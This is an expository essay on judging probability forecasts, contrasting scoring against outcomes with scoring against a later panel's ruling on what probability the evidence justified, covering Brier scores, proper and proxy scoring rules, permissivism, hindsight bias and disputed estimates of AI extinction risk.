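# Judging whether an event happened versus judging what probability was justified beforehand

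## Two questions to ask about a past forecast

A probability forecast gives the chance of an event, such as 30% for rain tomorrow or 10% for a dam failing within ten years. Meteorologists, epidemiologists, financial risk managers and members of public forecasting websites routinely make these forecasts. People can judge a forecast afterwards in two ways. The usual way is to wait until the event has happened or its deadline has passed, then compare the forecast with the result. The other is to ask a panel later what probability the evidence supported on the day of the forecast.

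Suppose two engineers inspect a dam and estimate the probability that it will fail within ten years. The first says 1% and the second says 10%. Ten years later, the dam is still standing. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. The outcome counts as 0 here because the dam did not fail. The first engineer scores 0.01² = 0.0001 and the second scores 0.10² = 0.01, which is a hundred times worse. A forecast of 0% would have scored 0, which is better than either.

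Both engineers had told the owners to expect the dam to stand, so its survival for ten years did not settle which figure the inspection supported. The survey may have shown sound concrete, in which case 1% was the right estimate. Or it may have shown seepage of a kind that causes one dam in ten to fail within a decade, in which case the second engineer read the evidence correctly and the first one missed it.

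Event resolution scores a forecast on whether the event happened (1) or did not (0). A justified-probability ruling ("ruling") is a later panel's verdict on the probability that the evidence supported on the forecast date. To get one, the organisers fix the date, collect the survey data and reports as they stood then, and ask the panel for a number. That number replaces the 0 or 1 in the score. If the panel rules 8%, the engineer who said 1% scores 0.07² = 0.0049, the one who said 10% scores 0.02² = 0.0004, and their order reverses. Any ruling above 5.5%, the midpoint of the two forecasts, reverses it. A panel can be wrong. It also usually knows how things turned out, and the psychologists Fischhoff and Beyth reported that people tend to give an event a higher probability once they hear that it happened.

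### Outcome, justified probability and chance

Besides the result and the evidence there is the actual state of the dam, including any fault in the foundation that no survey of the day could have found. A die makes the difference easier to see. A casino opens a sealed box of dice from a reputable maker. One die has a flaw that nobody has reason to suspect, and it lands on six half the time. A gambler puts the probability of a six on the first roll at 1/6, and the die shows a six. A judge could compare his forecast with any of these:

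- the outcome, which is 1, because the six came up;
- the justified probability, which is the probability that the evidence available on the forecast date supported, whatever happened afterwards, and here is 1/6;
- the chance, which is how likely the event really was, given how the world stood, including facts nobody then knew, and here is 1/2.

The gambler's Brier score is 0.69 against the outcome, 0.11 against the chance and 0 against the justified probability. He made no avoidable mistake, and only the last score reflects that.

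Philosophers make similar distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) lists three main concepts: objective evidential support, as when seismological data make a Californian earthquake probable; an agent's degree of confidence; and a physical concept that applies to things like radium atoms regardless of what anyone thinks. Justified probability is a form of evidential support, and chance is a form of the physical concept. A forecaster's number expresses her confidence, which may match neither. In an example from The Wire Science, an online publication, a fair coin has an equal propensity to land either way, yet one speaker seems right to put the probability that it landed heads at 75%. Another speaker who says 60% is wrong, even if that is exactly how confident he feels.

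The justified probability of an event may also differ from every chance the event could actually have had. The online post *Disentangling some important forecasting concepts terms* describes five red dice and five green dice. Dice of one colour are normal and dice of the other land on six half the time, but the players do not know which colour is which. Ten people take a die each and roll in turn. Before anyone rolls, the best estimate of the probability that the last player will get a six is 1/3, halfway between 1/6 and 1/2, although no die has a 1/3 chance of landing on six. The last player then learns a good deal from the nine earlier rolls about which colour is loaded, and her best estimate moves towards 1/6 or 1/2. A ruling on whether a forecast was justified must therefore specify the date of the forecast, because a panel that took the nine rolls into account would be judging her later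 estimate instead of the one made before anyone rolled.

Even with a date set, the panel's task is still partly unclear. The online essay *Retrospective forecasting* considers how likely the Confederacy was to win the American Civil War on the eve of the Battle of Gettysburg in 1863. On one reading, the question is about chance, and the answer depends on how much physical randomness affects battles and elections. The essay prefers a reading in which the judge uses only facts about the world from before the battle. This reading makes sense even if physics is deterministic, because nobody in June 1863 had perfect knowledge. The judge may still apply today's best understanding of how wars go to those facts. In a variant, the judge must also rely on the theories of the time.

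The essay treats the variant as a mild change. That is probably right for learning from history, but the change can matter a great deal when scoring a forecaster. If a panel judges an engineer's report using a theory of seepage that her profession worked out only after she signed the report, it penalises her for not applying a theory that didn't yet exist. Organisers who want a ruling should tell the panel which version they mean.

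### What the Brier score rewards

In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) trace the Brier score to a 1950 paper by Brier, who wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". They write it as (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. On Metaculus, a website that scores thousands of forecasters, the users' combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021.

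Brier's rule is proper, meaning that a forecaster expects the best score when she reports what she believes. The engineer believes that the dam has a 10% probability of failing. If she reports 10%, her expected score is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.090. If she lowers her report to 1% to reassure the owners, her expected score is 0.1 × 0.99² + 0.9 × 0.01² = 0.0981, which is worse. If she exaggerates the risk to 20%, it is 0.100, which is worse still. In general, a forecaster who believes p and reports r has an expected score of p(1 − p) + (r − p)². Her report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when r equals p.

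Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the owners scored the gap between forecast and result without squaring it, the same engineer would expect an average gap of 0.18 from an honest 10% and 0.10 from a report of 0%, so she would score better by reporting no risk at all. Administrative details can cause a similar problem. Metaculus refuses to move a question's closing time earlier retroactively when the timing of the event affects the outcome, because doing so would make its scoring improper.

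Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster does best to report the probability she believes, but a sincere belief can still be badly founded. If a panel's number replaces the outcome y in the score, she does best to report the number she expects from the panel, so she has an incentive to match any error she can foresee in its ruling.

### Good forecasts and lucky outcomes

How well a forecast reflects the evidence is a separate question from how well it scores against the outcome. Suppose the evidence about the dam supported 10%, making 10% the good forecast and 1% the bad one. Their Brier scores against the outcome are as follows.

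| Forecast | Dam stands (lucky) | Dam fails (unlucky) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (good) | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 1% (bad) | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |

The bad forecast with the lucky outcome gets the best score in the table. The good forecast with the unlucky outcome scores 0.81, far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. A judge who knows only that the dam stands needs other evidence to decide whether the forecast was good.

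Historians face the same difficulty when they judge decisions, because the same record of victories and defeats can fit both a skilful leader and a reckless one. According to *Retrospective forecasting*, Lincoln may have been a skilful politician who won an inevitable war, or a reckless one who risked the Union on even odds when negotiation offered better prospects. Napoleon may have won his early victories through genius, with the 1812 invasion of Russia as the exception. Or he may have been as reckless in his earlier campaigns as he was in Russia, and his opponents' mistakes saved him until then.

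A single outcome gives some information about a forecast, though usually very little when the event is rare. Suppose one engineer gave a dam a 1% chance of collapsing within ten years and a second gave it 10%. The first forecast made survival 99% probable and the second made it 90% probable, so if the dam stands, someone who initially found the two equally credible should now favour the first by about 52 to 48. A collapse would be more informative, since it was ten times as probable under the second forecast, but the first engineer might still have read the evidence properly and been unlucky.

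Many outcomes can show which of the two forecasters is better. Suppose the engineers gave the same two forecasts for each of a hundred different dams, and ten failed. The engineer who says 1% scores better by 0.0099 on each of the ninety dams that stand, but worse by 0.1701 on each of the ten that fail. Her average is 0.0981, which is worse than her colleague's 0.0900. If only one dam fails, her average is 0.0099 and his is 0.0180, and she deserves the better score. The number of questions needed for such a gap to be informative depends on how rare the event is and how close the forecasts are.

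People normally compare forecasters this way. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, describes how the political scientist Philip Tetlock asked people to spread ten points over three possible results of a political or economic event. To score well on calibration, they needed the results they had given a 10% probability to happen about 10% of the time. Metaculus likewise says its scores measure skill better as forecasts on many topics accumulate. Waghmare and Ziegel add that the best possible forecaster scores best in the long run under any proper scoring rule, but that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

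The outcomes need to be reasonably separate from one another. A thousand rolls of the casino's flawed die would show sixes about half the time, since that is its chance of a six, but they would not show that the gambler was wrong to give 1/6 before the first roll. He should have changed his estimate by the hundredth. Testing his reasoning would take a thousand different dice from sealed boxes, nearly all of them fair. A long record also measures the forecaster's general reliability, not the quality of each forecast. It gives the owners of one dam a reason to trust her, but it does not show whether she read their survey correctly.

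### Fixed criteria and human judgment

Deciding whether an event happened takes some human judgment too, because someone has to define what will count as the event and someone has to apply that definition later. David Manheim discussed this in two blog posts listed in the March 2021 issue of *Forecasting Newsletter* (Sempere, 2021). The earlier post surveys methods of resolving questions. The later one, *Systematizing Epistemics* (2021), compares question-writing with accounting. American accounting standards rely more on detailed rules, which put the hard decisions at the start, while international standards rely more on general principles and leave the details until a case comes up.

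Rules work well when people distrust the judge or need to know in advance what he will decide. Police officers find it easier to defend a speeding ticket than a charge of "unsafe" driving. But rules fail when circumstances change. A question about the number of COVID-19 cases in the first half of 2020 could become a question about how fast governments deployed tests. Manheim sees a conflict of interest between forecasters, who want clear rules, and the readers and sponsors of forecasts, who want an answer to the question they meant to ask.

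Manheim does not want to go back to punditry. A pundit who predicts "increased Chinese aggression this year" can claim success whatever happens, but he can't do that if the question is whether a confrontation between countries in the South China Sea will cause a death by December. Manheim's principles therefore call for questions with a known period, resolution date and resolution method, a final decision-maker whom the organisers choose beforehand, and a scoring rule that forecasters understand and cannot easily game. He thinks automatic resolution is usually better than subjective decisions. If a question still proves ambiguous, he thinks its intent should guide the answer. He also suggests that "the best published estimate" may be a more reliable criterion than the number from one named source, since sources can shut down.

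A reader commented on Manheim's post that extra fidelity to a question's intent did not justify the uncertainty about how the question would resolve. The reader had lost confidence in Polymarket, a site where people trade on the results of events, after what the reader saw as a change to the criteria of its market on the US election. Manheim then narrowed the claim, saying that intent should affect the resolution only when the wording is ambiguous. The reader answered that wording which is clear to one person is unclear to another. Manheim gave the example of a question on whether Democrats would pass H.R. 2280, a gun-control bill, with 51 Senate votes. That question is perfectly clear, but its answer would be misleading if Congress folded the same provisions into another bill. A question about "a bill such as H.R. 2280" is closer to what people care about but harder to resolve.

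For a large contest among strangers, the reader seems to have the better argument, and Manheim concedes in his post that ambiguity works badly in large and varied groups. Ruling on what probability was justified requires much more trust in the judges than anything the two of them were discussing, because careful drafting can settle in advance whether a Senate vote counts, but not whether the evidence about a dam supported 8%. Manheim's advice to fix the method and choose the decision-maker beforehand therefore matters more for these rulings.

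Such a panel is easy to confuse with one that only decides what happened. Metaculus compares its resolution criteria to a legal contract, and its administrators apply them as written where they can. They resolve a question as Ambiguous when the facts remain unclear, and annul it when the facts are clear but the question didn't provide for them. Forecasters get no score in either case. Metaculus appoints a Resolution Council for its most important questions to make ambiguous resolutions less likely. The council is a person or group with authority to choose the resolution that best fits the question.

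Suppose the dam's spillway collapses and floods a road while the main wall holds. A Resolution Council would decide whether that was a failure as the question defines it, and it should use everything known about the accident. For a question of this type, the council answers yes or no, and the forecasts then go through ordinary event resolution. A panel that rules on the justified probability has to leave the accident out. It needs the survey as it stood ten years earlier, and it can give 3% or 12% whether or not the spillway collapsed.

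Even when a forecasting question resolves to a percentage, that percentage may have nothing to do with the probability that was justified beforehand. If rain ends a baseball game in the seventh inning with one team three runs ahead, the organisers of a forecasting contest might resolve the question to the percentage of past games that teams in that position went on to win. This percentage replaces the missing result, and it depends on innings played after the forecasts closed.

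## Philosophical arguments: is there a fact for the panel to find?

A panel's ruling that the evidence about a dam supported 8% can be right or wrong only if that evidence supported some probability. The gambler's evidence about the casino's die clearly supported 1/6. The evidence about the dam is nearly as clear if engineers have records of many dams with similar seepage. Levinstein (2015), in *Permissive Rationality and Sensitivity*, gives harder cases, such as whether Hillary Clinton would win in 2016 and whether Greece would leave the euro by 2020. The best-informed pundits and economists disagreed about these, and Levinstein thinks they would still have disagreed after sharing all their information. Philosophers dispute whether two people who disagree on the same evidence can both be fully rational.

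### One probability or several

The uniqueness thesis holds that, given any body of evidence and any claim, exactly one probability for the claim is fully rational. The philosopher Roger White defended a version of it in 2005. Permissivists deny the thesis and hold that, in at least some cases, several probabilities are fully rational on the same evidence. *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* reports that permissivists say their view should be the default, because a single such case would refute uniqueness.

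Titelbaum and Kopec, in *When Rational Reasoners Reason Differently*, distinguish several claims called uniqueness. One is that evidence supports a hypothesis to a specific degree. Another is that everyone with that evidence must believe the hypothesis to that degree. Someone can accept the first and reject the second, because nobody can work out a probability to many decimal places. If the evidence supports exactly 70%, a person who says 68% may still be reasoning well. A panel needs only the first claim. It can rule 70% without accusing the forecaster who said 68% of being irrational, and her score against the ruling is only 0.0004.

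White argues for uniqueness by supposing that the same evidence makes it rational for one juror to believe that the defendant is guilty and for another to believe that he is innocent. White argues that a juror who weighs this evidence would then have no better chance of reaching the truth than one who swallows a pill that produces a belief at random. Titelbaum and Kopec reply with an imaginary room of ten people who share all their evidence but reason by different methods. On every question, nine of them reach the right answer and one reaches the wrong one, and nobody can predict who will be wrong. Each person is therefore right 90% of the time, while the pill would make her right only 50% of the time. Titelbaum and Kopec think each person may rationally believe what her own method recommends, even though she knows that somebody in the room has rationally concluded the opposite.

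They also think, more radically, that evidence supports a claim only relative to a method of reasoning, except perhaps where it proves or refutes the claim outright, and that more than one method is rational. One method might favour simple explanations, while another favours explanations that fit the data closely. In Bayesian terms, a method is a set of starting probabilities that a person updates as evidence comes in, so people with different starting probabilities can study the same survey and reach different figures. If Titelbaum and Kopec are right, "the evidence supported 8%" is incomplete, just as "the train was moving at 80 km/h" is incomplete until someone says relative to what. The panel would be reporting the figure it reached from the survey using its own method.

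*A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* lists three ways that defenders of uniqueness can explain apparent cases of reasonable disagreement: the two people have slightly different evidence, one of them has made a mistake, or the single rational attitude is imprecise and covers both their figures. The first explanation fits the room of ten, since each person knows the result of her own reasoning but not the results of the other nine. On the third, a panel should report a range, which many permissivists would also recommend. Schoenfield, in *What Is at Stake in the Permissivism Debate?*, suggests that on some views the disagreement between uniqueness and permissivism is close to merely verbal. For scoring purposes that seems right about ranges, because a panel that reports 5% to 12% treats forecasts the same way under either theory. The theories still differ over whether a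 panel that reports 8% could be correct.

### A one-off event

Suppose a panel has to rule on how probable it was, at the start of 2015, that Greece would leave the euro by 2020. No country had ever left. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor quote Philip Tetlock's suggestion that one could still compare the case to failed negotiations, states withdrawing from international agreements, or forced currency conversions. Imagine that these comparisons gave probabilities of 30%, 10% and 3%.

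If uniqueness is true, there is a right way to weigh the comparisons together with everything else known about Greece, and it yields one figure, say 12%. A panel that ruled 20% would then be wrong by eight percentage points, and might never find out, because uniqueness doesn't provide a method for finding the right figure. Levinstein notes that philosophers have proposed serious candidates for the one rational way of assigning probabilities, but that none has come close to general acceptance.

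Moderate permissivists think that rationality allows several probabilities and excludes others. In Levinstein's example, rationality might require assigning a probability between 30% and 40% to Clinton winning. A panel of moderate permissivists could report that the evidence about Greece supported anything from 5% to 20%. It could then fault a forecaster who said 60%, but it would have no grounds for preferring 6% to 15%. If its members could not agree on where the range ended, they might agree only that 60% was unreasonable.

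Strict subjective Bayesians require only that a person's probabilities be consistent with one another. Levinstein objects that this would allow someone with ordinary evidence to think it very unlikely that rain will fall anywhere on Earth in the next decade. If the strict view were true, a panel could find only errors of logic and arithmetic, which few people who want a panel will find plausible.

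Panel members can also learn from one another. Many philosophers have thought that under permissivism a rational person may keep her figure when she meets an equally rational person who disagrees. Levinstein argues against this. Suppose Alice gives Clinton a 30% chance of winning and Bob says 25%. If Alice plans to keep her figure whatever Bob's turns out to be, she must think his adds no information about the election to hers. She has no evidence for that. Anyone predicting an election would rather see a poll of 5,000 voters and a less reliable poll of 500 than the larger poll alone. Levinstein concludes that Alice and Bob should each revise their figures, though not necessarily until they agree.

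Titelbaum and Kopec reach a similar conclusion with numbers. Suppose each person in their room gives either 90% or 10% to every claim. A woman who says 90% picks one of the others at random and hears 10%. If the claim is true, she is in the majority, and only one of the other nine would have said 10%. If it is false, all nine would have. She was as likely to hear 10% about a true claim (0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1) as about a false one (0.1 × 1 = 0.1), so she should now say 50%. She already knew before asking that at least one person disagreed with her, and that gave her no reason to change her answer.

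Even permissivists therefore have reason to combine the figures on a panel. But the combined figure may draw on information that no forecaster had. In a room where the majority is always right, somebody who polled everyone would know the answer and would rule 100% or 0%. Scoring a member who said 90% against a ruling of 100% would penalise her for not knowing what nine other people thought. Organisers should decide whether other people's opinions count as evidence available on the forecast date.

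They could also give the same file to two panels that do not communicate. If one panel ruled 5% and the other 20%, the scores would depend heavily on who served, regardless of whether a panel had made a mistake or the evidence permitted both figures. Close agreement would not prove that the evidence supported a single figure, since the panels might share a method or a prejudice.

### Probabilities of extinction from AI

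Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether anyone can justify a probability of human extinction from AI, leaving aside whether a correct figure exists. They object to using such probabilities in public policy. They write that if they announced an 80% probability that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would take it seriously without seeing their evidence. They think a government needs reasons it can explain to the public before it imposes burdensome restrictions, such as limits on the open release of AI models. In their view, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways, and none of them works for extinction from AI.

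Inductive estimates come from past cases. A car insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and its estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it chooses. People have proposed comparing extinction from AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these comparisons helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

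Deductive estimates come from a reliable model. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and they can use the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency to estimate how often much larger ones occur. They can also calculate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. This works because an asteroid is a purely physical system, and nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and governance.

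Subjective estimates come from a forecaster's judgment, which she asks people to trust because of her record. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on existential risks in late 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% probability of extinction from AI by 2100, and a quarter of the experts gave 12% or more. The median among superforecasters, people with training and strong records in forecasting, was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the 75th percentile estimate among the experts was at least a hundred times the 25th percentile estimate among the superforecasters, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other.

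Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that any forecasting record could show who is right about very rare events. They compare a perfect forecaster, who always reports the true probability, with a cautious one who does the same but never goes below 1%. The two forecast different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts before the perfect forecaster was 95% likely to have the better Brier score.

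That number is so large mostly because the forecasters are given different events, so luck on everyday questions hides the small difference between the forecasters. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only where the true probability is below 1%. Under the same assumptions, about 800 such questions would be enough, though that still means about 80,000 questions in all. Organisers could reduce the total by choosing mostly improbable events. It is harder to answer Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection, that a forecaster who is good at elections, or even at ordinary rare events, may have no skill at predicting extinction from AI.

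Narayanan and Kapoor themselves largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander, who they say has refuted the claim that probabilities for one-off events are wrong in principle. Tetlock thinks even surprises like the collapse of the Soviet Union belong to useful reference classes. Other defenders of such probabilities point out that people who refuse to give numbers use words instead, and that readers interpret those words very differently from one another. On 28 January 2022 President Biden called a Russian invasion of Ukraine a "distinct possibility". Metaculus users put the probability at 45% that day, up from 34% in mid-December, and at 70% two weeks later. The invasion began on 24 February. Readers could see from the figures, but not from Biden's phrase, how far opinion had moved. However, there are many more precedents for invading a neighbour than for extinction.

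A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how they can say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk if nobody can estimate that risk. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That answers the complaint that they examine only overestimates, but they still need to support their own prediction about restrictions.

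Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about legitimacy applies less strongly to a panel that scores forecasters, since its rulings don't restrict anyone's freedom. Their demand for grounds still applies. A panel ruling on the dam can point to past failures among dams with the same kind of seepage. A panel ruling on extinction from AI would have to rely on its own judgment, as the forecasters did, and Narayanan and Kapoor would call its number a guess about other guesses. The panel could still reject a forecast that had no evidence behind it, as they do with the aliens. A believer in uniqueness can accept nearly all of this, since the evidence may support one exact figure that nobody knows how to find.

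### Whether a panel should use the outcome

If a panel can be unsure what the evidence supported, it might learn something about that from what happened. Psychologists usually treat using the outcome this way as an error, which they call hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, trace it partly to selective memory and people's motives. Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, accepts that an event's occurrence does not change how strongly the earlier evidence supported it, but argues that the occurrence can be evidence of how strong that support was.

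One of Hedden's arguments applies when the judge has not seen all the evidence. Jurors in a railway case read a briefing about a dangerous stretch of track, but a long-serving employee may have noticed things that the briefing leaves out. If a train then derails, it becomes more likely that the employee had seen signs of trouble. This assumes that evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it.

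Titelbaum and Kopec question that premise. They do not see how anyone could count all the possible bodies of evidence, and they note that for most of history people's evidence about the smallest bits of matter was badly misleading. They find the premise more plausible for ordinary, practical matters, so it seems safer for a question about a railway track than for one about the future of the euro. Organisers can also make this argument less relevant by giving the panel a fuller file.

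Hedden's other argument applies even when the file is complete. Suppose a judge has data on a chemical and a rare cancer but has forgotten how to write one step of the analysis. She finds two methods equally credible. The first gives an exposed person a 99.9% probability of cancer, and the second gives 0.1%. If she then learns that an exposed person did get cancer, she should become almost certain that the first method was correct.

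The same reasoning applies to the dam. A judge has the complete survey and thinks the survey was equally likely to have supported a probability of 1% or 10%, so her estimate is the average, 5.5%. She then learns what happened to the dam.

- If it failed, the odds in favour of the 10% reading are 0.10 to 0.01, or 10 to 1. Her new estimate is (10 × 10% + 1 × 1%) / 11, or about 9.2%.
- If it stood, the odds are 0.90 to 0.99, or 10 to 11. Her new estimate is (10 × 10% + 11 × 1%) / 21, or about 5.3%.

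She expected a failure with probability 5.5%, so her average estimate after seeing the outcome would be 0.055 × 9.2% + 0.945 × 5.3%, which is also about 5.5%. She therefore cannot predict beforehand whether her estimate will rise or fall on average.

The blog post *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* generalises Hedden's argument to people's estimates of their own earlier probabilities. Someone who learns that an event happened should raise her estimate of the probability she had given it if, and only if, she expects that probability to be correlated with the truth. This requires her to be unsure what the probability was. Her estimate should rise by the covariance between the earlier probability and the event, divided by the probability of the event. The judge of the dam can use the same formula, replacing her own earlier probability with the one the survey supported, and her estimate should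 rise by 0.002025 / 0.055, or 3.7 percentage points. If a judge knows the justified probability exactly, the covariance is zero and she should not change her estimate. Someone ruling on the gambler's die should therefore stay at 1/6 after seeing a six, because the six is evidence about the die's chance and not about what the gambler's evidence supported.

Critics can object that a perfectly rational judge would already know what any evidence supports, so she would have nothing to learn. Hedden replies that even someone who reasons perfectly shouldn't be certain that she has. He borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a perfect reasoner correctly proves a theorem and then hears that her coffee contained a drug that causes unnoticed errors in 99% of people. She ought to doubt her proof. The objection matters little to a real panel, because its members are not perfectly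 rational and need a way to correct their mistakes.

Permissivists object on different grounds, that if the evidence supported no single probability, the outcome cannot reveal one. Hedden anticipates a similar objection, saying that he needs only some ways of weighing evidence to be wrong, not all but one. A permissivist can accept that outcomes help to expose the wrong ones. But on this view, if 1% and 10% were both rational readings of the survey, the judge could not use the dam's failure to decide between them.

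Hedden defends only the direction of the shift, and he accepts that people may shift too far or for bad reasons. In the dam example, shifting correctly reduces the judge's expected squared error by only about 4%, from 0.002025 to 0.00195. If she overreacts to a failure and puts the probability above about 13%, she does worse on average than if she had ignored the outcome and always said 5.5%. How far people actually shift is a question for experiments.

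Even the correct shift causes a problem for scoring. The two engineers score equally if the panel rules 5.5%. If the ruling moves to 9.2% after a failure or to 5.3% after survival, the outcome alone determines which engineer scores better. Organisers introduced the panel to prevent this.

Hedden concludes that hiding the outcome from jurors may be a step in the wrong direction. A court needs one verdict, but a forecasting panel can rule both before and after it learns the outcome, and the organisers can publish both rulings. The blind ruling seems better for scoring. The panel can still use outcomes to improve, and Hedden says they should help people choose between theories of what evidence supports. If events the panel puts at 10% happen 30% of the time over hundreds of questions, its members should change their method.

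### Judging decisions and effort by results

Similar arguments arise over judging decisions by their outcomes. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, criticised research that treated this as a bias without establishing that it was one. Someone who cannot see a doctor's reasons for operating can treat the patient's recovery as a small piece of evidence that the reasons were good, but someone who has all the doctor's information has less excuse for doing so. In their earlier experiments, Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, made sure that participants understood they had all the relevant information available to the decision-maker. Participants therefore had no reason to use the outcome as a clue to missing facts, but Hedden's argument about the complete file could still apply, since they might still have been unsure what the facts supported.

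Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that Hershey and Baron's criticism relied on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of arguing that good decisions lead to good results, that this result was good, and that the decision must therefore have been good. The charge works against anyone who treats the conclusion as certain, but not against someone who only raises her probability that the decision was good. Hedden proves that if A makes B more probable, then B makes A more probable. The increase may be tiny, as when a dam's survival moved the odds between the two engineers from even to 52 to 48.

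Economists have a further reason to look at results. In 1979 Bengt Holmström showed that when an employer cannot see how hard someone works, an additional measure, even a noisy one, can improve the contract if it carries information about effort that the existing measures lack. Suppose a dam has a 2% probability of failing if an engineer inspects it carefully and a 6% probability if she inspects it carelessly. Owners who think the two equally likely should put the probability of carelessness at 75% if the dam fails and 49% if it stands. Tying some of the engineer's pay to the dam's survival would therefore give her a reason to take care.

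A pay cut under such a contract does not mean the engineer was careless. In Holmström's model, the employer sets the pay so that she will choose to work hard, so he can be confident that she did even when the result is bad. He cuts her pay anyway, because she would have had less reason to work hard if she had expected him to relent. The contract also exposes her to bad luck, so he must pay her more on average. If he could watch her work, he could pay her for the work itself and ignore the result.

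A panel with the engineer's survey, notes and calculations is closer to that position, but it still cannot see everything she did on the dam. Organisers who want to encourage careful work could award part of a prize on outcomes and part on blind rulings. The panel would then have no need to consider the outcome when estimating what the survey supported.

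## The mathematics of scoring a forecast against a ruling

Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting tools, has proposed that organisers score some forecasts against a ruling by well-calibrated experts instead of against the outcome. He grants that outcomes have advantages, since nobody has to check whether they are calibrated, but he suspects that scoring against them is a wasteful way to pay for work on important questions.

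His thought experiment concerns a forecast of a whole distribution. Everyone can see the shape of 99.99% of it, but a sliver at the far right is much more complicated. For example, the forecast might be of the highest level a river will reach next year, with the sliver covering floods that would overtop the levee. A forecaster could spend months studying the sliver, but in nearly every year the river stays within the range everyone agreed on, and her work doesn't change her winnings. In a betting market she might also have to lock up a large stake for a long time. If experts rule on the whole distribution instead, they agree with everyone about the ordinary range, so the differences between forecasters' scores come from the sliver.

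Rulings make the reward steadier without making it larger on average. Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of a flood next year at 1 in 1,000, a rival puts it at 1 in 10,000, and the first is right. Her average lead in Brier score is 0.00000081, whether the organisers score against outcomes or an exact ruling. To make this lead worthwhile, they might pay $100 million per point. With the ruling, she earns $81 more than her rival every year. With outcomes, she earns $99 less in each year without a flood and $179,901 more in a year with one, which she may not live to see. One reader of Gooen's proposal suggested keeping outcomes and multiplying the reward for rare events, which would leave her with the riskier of these two payment schemes.

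Gooen also passed on the objection that a forecaster who knows better than the judges will lose points to people who merely agree with them. Suppose she believes the probability is 10% and expects the judges to rule 3%. Her penalty is 0.0049 if she reports 10% and 0 if she reports 3%. The objector suggested that organisers could later score the judges on the outcome, or compensate forecasters the judges had wronged. A simple version would give equal weight to a forecaster's score against the ruling and her score against the outcome. Her best report would then be 6.5%, which is closer to her belief but still dishonest.

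### From a ruling to a Brier score

In the formulas below, y is the forecast, q is the ruling, θ (theta) is the justified probability and ω (omega) is the outcome, either 1 or 0. The formula quoted earlier from Waghmare and Ziegel used y for the outcome, but papers on scoring against proxies often use it for the forecast.

The score used so far is (y − q)². Organisers could also take the ruling at its word and ask what Brier score the forecast would get on average if the event happened with probability q. The forecast would score (1 − y)² with probability q and y² the rest of the time, so the expected score is

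q(1 − y)² + (1 − q)y² = q − 2qy + y² = (y − q)² + q(1 − q).

Multiplying out the brackets gives the middle expression, because the two terms in qy² cancel. Adding and subtracting q² gives the last one.

The scores from the two methods differ only by q(1 − q), which depends only on the ruling and is therefore the same for everyone who answered the question. If a panel rules 8% on the dam, the engineer who said 1% has an expected score of 0.0785 and the one who said 10% has 0.0740. Under the simpler method, they score 0.0049 and 0.0004. Both methods rank the engineers in the same order, with the same margin of 0.0045.

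The extra term matters when forecasters answer different questions. A perfect forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.25 on a question where the true probability is 50%, and 0.09 where it is 10%, so someone who chooses easier questions will look better than an equally good colleague. Under (y − q)², a perfect forecast scores 0 on either question if the ruling is exact. If rulings are inexact, its expected score is the rulings' average squared error, which may still vary with the subject.

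### Which errors in a ruling do harm

No panel will be exact every time. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) identifies which errors matter. The paper considers questions whose outcomes arrive too late to be useful, such as whether people will have travelled to Mars by 2030, or which party will win each of the 50 US states on the same election night. An intelligence agency that wants to hire good forecasters can't wait for years of events either. The paper proves that the squared score against a proxy, here the panel's ruling, is strictly proper if and only if the proxy is unbiased.

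The proof needs one fact about averages. Suppose that when the justified probability is θ, panels would rule m on average, with some rulings above m and some below. A forecaster who reports y then expects a score of

(y − m)² + the variance of the rulings.

The variance is the average squared distance of the rulings from m. Her report cannot change it, so she gets the best expected score by reporting m. If m equals θ for every value of θ, her unique best report is the truth. If m differs from θ for even one value of θ, she gets a better expected score at that value by reporting m instead of the truth. This proves the theorem in both directions.

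An unbiased ruling need not be close to the truth in any single case. Suppose the evidence about a dam supports 10%, and a panel is equally likely to rule 0% or 20%, so every ruling is wrong. An engineer who says 10% always scores 0.01, while one who says 1% averages 0.0181. The difference, 0.0081, is the same as it would be if the panel always ruled 10%.

Scoring a forecast against the outcome is a special case of the theorem. The outcome is 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise, so its average is θ, which makes it an unbiased proxy with variance θ(1 − θ). Witkowski and colleagues use this to show that proper proxy scores include ordinary proper scores. Organisers choosing between outcomes and rulings are therefore choosing between two noisy proxies for the same number, as long as events happen about as often as the evidence suggested.

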